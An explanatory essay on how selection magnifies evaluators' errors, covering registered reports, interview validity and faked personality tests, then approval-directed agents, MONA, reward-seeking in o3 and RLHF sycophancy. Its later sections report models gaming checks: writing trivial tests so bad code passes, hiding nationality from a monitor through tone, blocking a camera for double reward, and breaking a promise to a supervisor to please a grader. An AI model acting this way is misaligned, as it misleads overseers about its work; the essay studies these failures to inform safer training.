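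Registered reports remove the selection of lucky results because the journal decides whether to publish a study before the data are collected. If a journal accepted the plan for the 50-person study of the course, the published estimate would be too high as often as too low. Over many such studies, the estimates would average 0.20, the real effect, instead of 0.50. Authors also gain little from p-hacking, because publication no longer depends on a significant result.

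Reviewers can still misjudge the plan. If they miss that people who chose the course were already more motivated than those who didn't, the journal will publish a misleading result, and anyone who repeats the study with the same flaw may get the same answer. Reviewers of plans probably also disagree about as much as reviewers of conference papers, and the plans they rate highest will on average be somewhat worse than they look. Reviewers don't seem to insist on clearer hypotheses, either. O'Mahony judged 69% of the hypotheses in registered reports to be clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in ordinary papers.

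Readers can also reintroduce the selection that the journal avoided. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive results received more citations in both formats. If people mostly cite the registered studies that found a significant effect of the course, they will again conclude that the effect is about 0.50. But the other 83% will also have been published, so anyone who averages all the studies can recover the real effect.

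## Hiring: interviews, tests and applicants who learn what pleases

In hiring, the interviewer is the approver, and employers can check the interviewer's choices against how the people they hire later perform. Job performance is a partial measure of true value, because it is usually judged by a manager, and a confident manner that impresses an interviewer may also impress a manager. Like funders, employers never learn how the people they rejected would have done.

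### How well interviews predict performance

Researchers summarize a hiring method by its *validity coefficient*, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A coefficient of 1 would mean the scores predict performance perfectly, and 0 would mean they don't predict it at all. Errors that interviewers share lower this coefficient but raise measured reliability.

In the normal model, the coefficient replaces the square root of reliability. Multiplying the coefficient by the expected maximum (1.54 for 10 applicants, 2.51 for 100) gives the expected performance of the top-rated applicant, in standard deviations above the average applicant. The table shows the results for estimates collected in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares them with an influential 1998 summary by Schmidt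 and Hunter.

| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, newer estimate | Best-rated of 10 | Best-rated of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful at the time. By the newer estimates, an employer who gives 10 people a structured interview can expect a better hire than one who gives 100 people an unstructured interview.

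The best-rated of 100 applicants in structured interviews would perform, on average, 1.05 standard deviations above the mean, around the 85th percentile of applicants. About one time in eight, that person would still turn out worse than the average applicant. Results also vary widely between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80% of validities for structured interviews between 0.18 and 0.66, so the average performance of the best-rated of 100 could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.66 standard deviations above the mean.

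A newer meta-analysis is *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025). According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), it covered more than 30,000 people and found that interviews explain only 9% of the variation in job performance. That is equivalent to a correlation of 0.30, which falls between the two interview figures in the table. At that correlation, the best-rated of 10 applicants would perform 0.46 standard deviations above average.

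### Why the estimates fell

Most of the drop since 1998 comes from a dispute about range restriction. As with funded grants, scores correlate less with results among the people an employer hires than they would among all applicants, so researchers adjust the coefficient upwards. If the employer hired the top half on interview scores alone, the scores of those hired would be only 60% as spread out as those of all applicants, and the adjustment could raise the coefficient by up to two-thirds.

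Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept the formula but argue that researchers applied it to the wrong studies. In about 80% of validity studies, the people who took the test already had the job and had been hired by some other method. Hiring by one method narrows the spread of scores on another only to the extent that the two are correlated. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the spread shrinks by no more than about 10% unless the employer hired fewer than one applicant in ten. Earlier reviews had taken large adjustments from the other 20% of studies and applied them to every study.

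Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that making no adjustment also rests on an assumption. They cite reviews from 1980 and 1984 that found about the same validity in both kinds of study, which suggests that both had similar amounts of restriction. They would estimate the spread among applicants from national test data and reduce it a little, because applicants for one job are more alike than the whole workforce. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), a reply to a separate critique by Oh, Le and Roth, Sackett's team wrote that they favour adjusting when the necessary information exists, but that strong restriction is probably uncommon in these studies. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, still call the new ranking "flawed and misleading",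 since a method could rank low only because its studies had more restriction.

Most of the newer estimates are not adjusted for range restriction, which is more likely to have made them too low than too high. The choice of estimate matters most for unstructured interviews, where the best-rated of 100 would be worth 0.95 with the 1998 figure instead of 0.48. Structured interviews do better in both sets of estimates, though Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) challenged that advantage by reanalysing older studies with other corrections, including one for unpublished results.

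### Confident interviewers and overruled tests

An interview can provide some information and still make decisions worse. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted other students' grades from background information such as earlier grades. Their predictions were worse when they also had an unstructured interview with the student.

Some interviewees had secretly answered questions at random, yet the interviewers formed impressions of them just as confidently. Watching a random interview instead of conducting it did little to stop people from finding meaning in it. In a third study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none. The participants were students predicting grades, not managers hiring staff, but managers also have to combine an interview with better evidence.

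Interviews can make hiring decisions worse when managers give them too much weight. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.40, an interview has a validity of 0.19, and the two are uncorrelated. Weighting them equally gives a combined validity of 0.42, slightly better than the test alone. If the manager gives the interview twice as much weight as the test, the combined validity falls to 0.35, which is worse than the test alone.

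Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happens when managers can overrule a hiring test, using data from 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, according to an earlier draft by the same economists, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers stayed about 15% longer once a location used the test, as reported in ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*.

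Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule a hiring test's recommendations more often had worse hires on average. If managers overruled the test because they had noticed something it missed, those who did so more often should have had better hires. The winner's curse would predict the worse hires, because a manager overrules the test when an applicant seems much better in person than on paper, and such applicants are often the ones the manager has overrated.

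The study compares managers' average results, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Length of stay is also a limited measure of performance, since a very good worker may leave early for a better job. When hiring for more skilled work, managers may know more that a test would miss.

### Do people who fake gather at the top?

Interviewers make random mistakes whatever applicants do, but applicants can also learn which answers employers like. This is easy on personality tests, where any applicant can guess whether to agree that they are a productive person, and the employer can't check the answer.

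Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, gave a personality test to 197 applicants and 73 current employees of a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort. Most of the jobs were seasonal, such as housekeeper or front desk clerk. The test included questions meant to detect people who deliberately present themselves too favourably. The employees knew that management wouldn't see their answers. Applicants scored about one standard deviation higher than employees on these questions, and 13% of applicants scored at least three standard deviations above the employees' average.

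Rosse and colleagues then ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness, the trait that best predicts performance across jobs, and looked at who would be hired on that ranking alone. The last column of the table comes from a simple model in which scores are normally distributed and extreme distorters score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average.

| Share hired | Number hired | Extreme distorters among them | Simple model |
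|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 162 | 13% | 13% |
| Top 50% | 81 | 23% | 24% |
| Top 20% | 32 | 44% | 42% |
| Top 10% | 16 | 56% | 57% |
| Top 5% | 8 | 88% | 70% |

So the extreme distorters were concentrated at the top, and they made up a larger share of hires when the firm was choosier. The 88% is seven people out of eight, which is too small a sample to distinguish it from the model's 70%. Some of the seven may also have been unusually conscientious people who answered honestly. Even among current employees, who had little reason to fake, distortion scores had an average correlation of about 0.23 with the different aspects of conscientiousness, compared with 0.43 among applicants.

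Other researchers had concluded that faking hardly matters. Rosse and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Ones and colleagues, in which scores for socially desirable answering barely correlated with job performance (0.01). Several studies had also found that adjusting for distortion didn't make personality tests significantly better at predicting performance.

Both findings can be true because a validity coefficient describes the whole pool, while an employer hires from the top of it. Sackett and colleagues estimate the validity of conscientiousness at 0.21. Suppose that is the figure for honest answers, and that 13% of applicants raise their scores by 1.5 standard deviations without being any more conscientious than the rest. Validity then falls only to 0.19, and a study of a few hundred people would almost certainly miss the change. But if the employer hires the top 5%, the average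 conscientiousness of its hires falls from 2.06 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.60. If it hires the top half, the average falls only from 0.80 to 0.73.

In this example the firm still gains by being more selective. The top 5% are more conscientious than the top 10%, who average 1.40, even though a larger share of them are fakers. But if fakers can raise their scores by more than two standard deviations, the model has a range of scores in which higher-scoring applicants are less conscientious on average. With a boost of three standard deviations, applicants who score 1.5 have an average conscientiousness of 1.1, while those who score 2.5 average only about 0.25. The harm would be greater still if less conscientious people faked more, because error and true value would then be correlated.

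Adjusting for distortion had a limited effect. When Rosse and colleagues subtracted each applicant's distortion score from their conscientiousness score, the number of extreme distorters fell from seven to four in the top eight, but only from nine to eight in the top 16. They had no data on job performance, so they couldn't test whether using the adjusted ranking would lead to better hires.

### When a tailored application costs almost nothing

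A personality test is easy to fake, but until recently a good cover letter took some work, because the applicant had to read the job advertisement and write something specific to it. Economists call such a letter a *costly signal*. Even if employers don't care about the letter itself, it can help them identify better workers, if those workers are more willing to make the effort. AI writing tools have removed most of that effort.

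In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024 on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short online tasks. The site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on whether the applicant had engaged with that particular job, and they set that part to zero when the text was nearly identical to another of the applicant's proposals.

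| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average score, proposals from the site's AI tool | none | 11.9 |
| Price cut that would raise the chance of being hired as much as one standard deviation of score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point of score | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Before ChatGPT, the best-tailored proposals won jobs nearly four times as often as the average proposal. The applicants who wrote them deserved some of that success, because they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Applicants spent only about a minute and a half, on average, between opening the advertisement and applying. But the same person wrote better-tailored proposals when they spent longer, and applicants who spent longer did better work once hired.

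The AI tool broke the first of these links. Among proposals written with it, those that took longer scored lower. Applicants who spent longer were still more likely to finish the job well, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals. Proposals from the tool scored on average 2.3 standard deviations above the old average, more than the boost at which high scores start to mislead in the faking example.

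Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the tool's introduction on the same site, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only people on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared changes in their letters with changes in other people's. Using the tool raised a letter's similarity to the job advertisement by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had previously written less tailored letters gained the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of an employer getting in touch by about 5%, but this result was sensitive to the method.

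After the tool launched, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar jobs. Employers also paid more attention to applicants' records on the site, and the correlation between reputation scores and hearing back rose by 22%. Relying on records protects employers from being fooled by a good letter, but makes it harder for newcomers to get their first job.

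These are measured changes in how informative applications were and how employers responded to them, but they don't show that employers hired worse people. Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring, pay or job completion, though their data end five months after the launch.

The larger effects that Galdin and Silbert report come from a simulation. They modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and inferred each applicant's ability from the price they asked and the effort they put into applying. Then they simulated the same market without written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but employers were about as well off as before, because the lower wages made up for the workers being less able.

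The simulation isolates the loss of information from everything else AI changed, such as how fast people can code. But it assumes written applications become completely useless, whereas employers in the real market still gave them some weight in 2024. It also depends on the model's account of why people put effort into applications. The lack of a measured change in job completion doesn't refute it, because completion is a crude measure of ability.

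### Making the pleasing answer harder to fake

Structured interviews and work samples change what an applicant has to do to get a high rating. In a structured interview, the interviewer might ask applicants to describe a time they dealt with an angry customer. Fixed questions and scoring leave less room for charm, and inventing a detailed example is harder than agreeing that one is patient. In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job, such as fixing a fault in a program. Practising for it can improve both the applicant's programming and their score, while practising for a personality test mainly improves the score.

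The top methods in Sackett and colleagues' ranking are all tied to a particular job, though most of them, especially work samples, predict performance less well than researchers once thought. The estimates come mostly from studies done before applicants had AI tools. If an applicant completes a work sample at home with AI, the employer is rating what the applicant and the AI can do together. That rating is useful if the job allows the same tools. Otherwise, the employer would need to supervise the test.

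Combining methods helps too, because someone who is good at faking a questionnaire won't necessarily do well in a structured interview. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.61 for the best weighting of six common methods. At that validity, the best-rated of 100 applicants would perform 1.53 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.05 for a structured interview alone.

The better methods are also harder to use on large numbers of people. Most employers don't have time to give structured interviews to hundreds of applicants, and work samples suit only people who already have some of the skills. An employer with 1,000 applicants will therefore often use cover letters or a questionnaire to choose 10 people to interview. This first step rejects 99% of applicants on the evidence that is easiest to fake, and even an excellent interview can only choose among the 10 who are left.

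## The proposal that an AI should do what its overseer would approve

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an AI that would choose every action by predicting how highly a human overseer would rate it. The overseer's approval would be the AI's only goal, rather than a means to something else.

### How the agent chooses

Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after, say, a few hours of thought, perhaps with assistants and powerful computers. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh doesn't actually rate anything, he can oversee many agents at once, in far more detail than he would have time for in reality.

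Most thinking about AI safety at the time assumed goal-directed agents, which choose the actions they expect to bring about some outcome. A goal-directed chess program makes good moves, while Arthur makes moves that Hugh would think are good. Arthur wouldn't play a brilliant move if Hugh couldn't see the point of it even after long thought.

Christiano accepted this limit in the hope of making mistakes less dangerous. Hugh only has to judge the next action, so he doesn't need to know what a good future looks like, as an overseer judging final outcomes would. As agents became more capable, they could help build stronger overseers, so nobody would have to specify a final goal at the start.

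Errors might also be easier to correct. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist changes, but Arthur would accept any change to its design that Hugh approved of. If Hugh rated actions carelessly out of apathy, Arthur would behave carelessly too, and people would soon notice.

Arthur's choice still depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to a detour and −100 to a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour.

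### Turner's objection

In 2022 another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, argued that developers should give up on agents of this kind. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that chooses plans by their predicted rating will carry out the highest-rated plan it considers.
2. Any real evaluator, human or machine, badly overrates some plans.
3. The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is that one of these comes out on top.
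4. An agent that aims at a high rating also has a reason to look for such plans, and a clever one can study the evaluator to find them.

Steps 1 to 3 are the severe form of the optimizer's curse. Step 4 turns the agent into a search that learns. A better evaluator makes misleading plans harder to find but doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to look for them. Turner expected the problem even with goals as simple as planting flowers, because the agent would be exploiting the evaluator's errors of judgment, not vagueness in the goal. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train an evaluator that can withstand an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

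Even if Hugh exists only in Arthur's predictions, some plan might come with an argument so persuasive that the predicted Hugh would give it the highest rating. Arthur wouldn't have to tamper with anything in the world for this to happen.

### How wide is the search?

Christiano's agent picks one action at a time, which greatly narrows the search. A robot that makes 20 moves, with four options each time, has about 1.1 trillion possible plans. If the overseer rates whole plans, overrating any one of them could lead the robot to choose it. Rating each move separately leaves only 80 options to rate.

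Turner accepted that misleading options should be a minor problem when the agent has few actions to choose from, but expected a smart agent to find seriously misleading actions once an action could be as rich as three paragraphs of English.

Even a wide search does harm only if the evaluator makes large enough errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the officer's case, considering more options always helps. Turner assumes errors closer to heavy-tailed ones, which are plausible for a person reading arbitrary text, since people do join cults and fall for frauds. Capping the ratings at 1 would help, as it does for grant panels, but Turner thought many bad plans would also get the maximum. The overseer would then have the same trouble as the yes-or-no approver when good options are rare.

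### Does the planner want the rating?

Turner imagines a mother whose child is neglecting school. She could make the child want to work hard, or want to do whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first the two children would behave alike. But if the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously prefers plans that involve the teacher, the child who aims at her judgment will eventually notice, and spend less time on work and more time near the gym. The child who wants to work hard may also choose badly, but has no reason to look for plans that fool anyone.

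By definition, Christiano's agent chooses the action with the highest predicted rating, so it is like the child who aims at the mother's judgment. The objection doesn't automatically apply to every model trained on ratings. Ratings shape a model's behavior, but as Turner stressed, the model may end up pursuing something other than high ratings.

Critics asked how anyone would produce the other child. Training might instead produce one who values difficult work for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses, and fails them. One critic pointed out that Turner's own sketch of a value-driven agent improves its plans by scoring them, which looks much like searching for a high score. Turner replied that the two agents would think of different plans, because only one of them had been rewarded for impressing an evaluator. This difference matters because an agent that searches for errors finds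 far more of them than one that encounters them by chance. But as the critic noted, it makes the safety of either agent depend on its training, which Turner's argument had mostly left out.

### Can the agent find plans that fool the overseer?

Models can learn to exploit flaws in how people or programs score them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games with built-in loopholes, including misleading measures of success and tasks in which the model evaluates itself. Language models trained in these games often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. Because the researchers put the loopholes there, the result doesn't show how often a careful person's judgment would have similar gaps.

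One critic of Turner doubted that misleading plans would be especially dangerous. A plan that fools a predicted Hugh does so through its description, and carrying it out might do very little. There is no particular reason to expect a search for misleading descriptions to find harmful plans or useful ones, so the agent might be useless, as when heavy-tailed errors are independent of true value.

### Three replies

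Some people replied that the search can be limited. Suppose one plan in a million fools the overseer. An agent that considers 100 plans has a one in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers ten million will typically find about ten. Turner agreed that the curse varies in strength, and that a person choosing among three research projects faces little risk from it. But a capable AI might do as much thinking as a whole society, and societies regularly produce dangerous ideas even though each person considers only a few. Developers might also avoid limits for fear of losing to competitors. Turner thought this fear was misplaced, because an agent that considers every plan wastes effort protecting its judgment from plans it generated itself.

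Christiano answered that the overseer can grow stronger along with the agent. The overseer would need to be only a little more capable than the agent at each stage, as long as the agent couldn't hide what it knew. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner objected that the checker loses this advantage when the inventor knows how the checker works and tries to get past it.

A commenter compared the problem to charitable funding, where applicants also write proposals to impress the funder. Funders respond by checking more carefully, and nobody concludes that funding is hopeless. Turner answered that funders have to deal with the applicants who exist, whereas AI developers are designing the applicant and needn't make it want to impress them. That is a good reason to prefer another design if developers know how to build one. If they don't, they are in much the same position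 as funders and must reduce the rate at which plans fool the overseer at least as fast as the search widens.

A third reply is that *an agent can foresee the problem*. Before searching, it can predict that the highest-rated of all possible plans would probably be misleading, and search in some other way. This works for an agent that cares about results, but one that cares only about the rating would have no reason to avoid a misleading plan.

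Christiano suggested a version of this for approval-directed agents. If Hugh's approval governs Arthur's thinking as well as its actions, Arthur will not search for ways to exploit Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would disapprove of that search. But Hugh could also misjudge a step in Arthur's thinking, so this may only move his errors from judging Arthur's actions to judging its thinking. It helps if Hugh can recognize a suspicious line of thought more easily than a misleading plan.

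### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it, often giving less weight to later ones:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA uses only the immediate reward and the overseer's forecast, a₁, of how useful the action will be later:

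r₁ + a₁

Training optimizes each step only for its immediate reward, but the agent can still learn to plan ahead because the overseer rewards steps that look useful for the rest of the task. The agent has no incentive to learn a plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

This removes the incentive for multi-step exploits, in which an early action sets up a high reward for a later one. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on three tasks they designed to allow such exploits, using the same ratings for both kinds of training.

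In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

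In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training never mentioned it, but learned to convey it through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The same change made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

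(The penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model with ordinary training still hid it.)

The third task was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes in, for twice the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but the exploit returned when it planned too far ahead. Even with a lot of noise, some planning distances gave good results without the exploit.

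MONA doesn't help with one-step errors. A model can still write code that recognizes the test questions and prints the expected answers, or flatter a user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. The winner's curse still applies at each step, so developers have to keep the steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

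The protection also depends on where the forecast comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. A prediction market could fail similarly. If traders noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the exploit.

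The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that surprise the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. A MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. In early 2025, the researchers thought monitoring was enough for the systems of the time and recommended MONA for much more capable ones.

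### Does training produce systems that aim at the rating?

A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to get a high rating behave identically whenever the ratings are right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

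Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy learned that the *grader*, the automated process that scores answers during training, prefers code in style A and that users prefer style B. The second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then used style A more often than the second did, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. Telling a model about the grader in a prompt works less well, because the model may not believe the claim or may suspect a test. The documents had to give users a different preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

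To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users seemed to slightly favour the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

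In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
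|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In its written reasoning, the late version of o3 sometimes recalled what OpenAI's leaders wanted and chose the grader's preference anyway. The gap also grew on a second test, about falsifying reports. In Christiano's proposal, Arthur is supposed to follow the judgment that a thoughtful overseer would reach, but the late o3 seemed to follow whatever process it believed was scoring it.

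Training that rewards cheating had an even clearer effect. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

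The evidence on ordinary training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs, a problem Højmark and colleagues had warned about. On present evidence, training on ratings can produce models that aim for high ratings, but doesn't always.

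### Why reward-seeking might spread

Reinforcement learning makes highly rated outputs more common, along with any other traits those outputs share. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how traits spread, also describes this process. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the trait's covariance with the reward, divided by the average reward. The equation's estimates closely matched what happened in language models they trained.

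Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about what the grader wants, and those answers earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the rest. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, that share rises to 11.8% after one round and 81% after 20, even if nobody rewards reasoning about the grader directly.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a related mathematical account of which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when the training tasks are more varied. If each of 20 training rounds uses a different kind of task with its own trick, training strengthens each trick only once but strengthens thinking about the grader in every round. In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate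 even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

Doing what the developers intended also works across many tasks, so varied training doesn't necessarily favour reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says models are far from certain to end up seeking reward or anything similar, partly because developers can change the training so that models with good motives get nearly as much reward. But wherever the grader makes mistakes, a model that predicts them will get more reward than one that does what the developers wanted. Adding more accurately rated tasks won't remove reward-seeking, because both models get the same reward on those tasks.

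## Models trained on human ratings

Training on ratings can concentrate a model's outputs on the raters' mistakes, whether or not the model aims for high ratings. The harm depends on whether the mistakes are random, come from a bias that raters share, or become more common as the model learns to produce answers that are harder to judge. Collecting more ratings helps only with random mistakes.

### How stable are people's ratings?

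In the usual form of RLHF, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people do this and then explain their choices. In a fifth of the comparisons, the page where they explained their choice presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One person chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

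The swaps came after the choices, so they don't show that the choices were wrong. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is a more direct sign of noise, since tossing a coin would give 50%. If the participant and the original rater err independently and equally often, each picks the better answer only about two-thirds of the time.

Random errors on this scale do little damage because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the training labels at random, reward model accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. If every close call is labeled wrong, the model has no correct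 labels for close calls to offset the errors.

Wu also used these reward models for best-of-n, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half of the labels had been reversed, and so carried no information, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. Yet the reward model's score for the winner still rose with every increase in n. This is chance overrating. (Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, not with new human ratings.)

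Once a reward model has learned from noisy labels, its errors are no longer random. It gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring the answer again doesn't reduce the error. The models Wu trained on useless labels also tended to score answers by length, which a language model could easily learn to exploit.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings don't reflect any preference. They looked for cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 25 involved content, such as greetings, on which nobody would have a stable opinion. Another 14 involved answers that people could reasonably judge in more than one way, such as a neutral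 reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model.

In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and an equivalent request at 0.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call much of this inconsistency occasion noise. It matters more than noise alone would, because less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency, which may be too strong. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room to vary, and with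 few raters per prompt, removing some at random would also reverse some majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether leaving out inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

### How training amplifies a liking for agreement

Raters share a bias toward answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it's wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on ratings makes sycophancy more common.

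In RLHF with the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the ideal model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the selection strength. A behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than answers that don't.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 20% of the starting model's answers agree with it. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so the reward model gives every agreeing answer half a point more than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β):

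| Selection strength β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 10 | 97% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row, and hiring more raters who share it would leave the half-point gap unchanged.

Even a reward model that prefers corrections on average can increase agreement with a false belief. Under strong selection the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh a better average for corrections. Best-of-n similarly makes agreement more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-rated answers. The effect is weak when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training has few agreeing answers to amplify.

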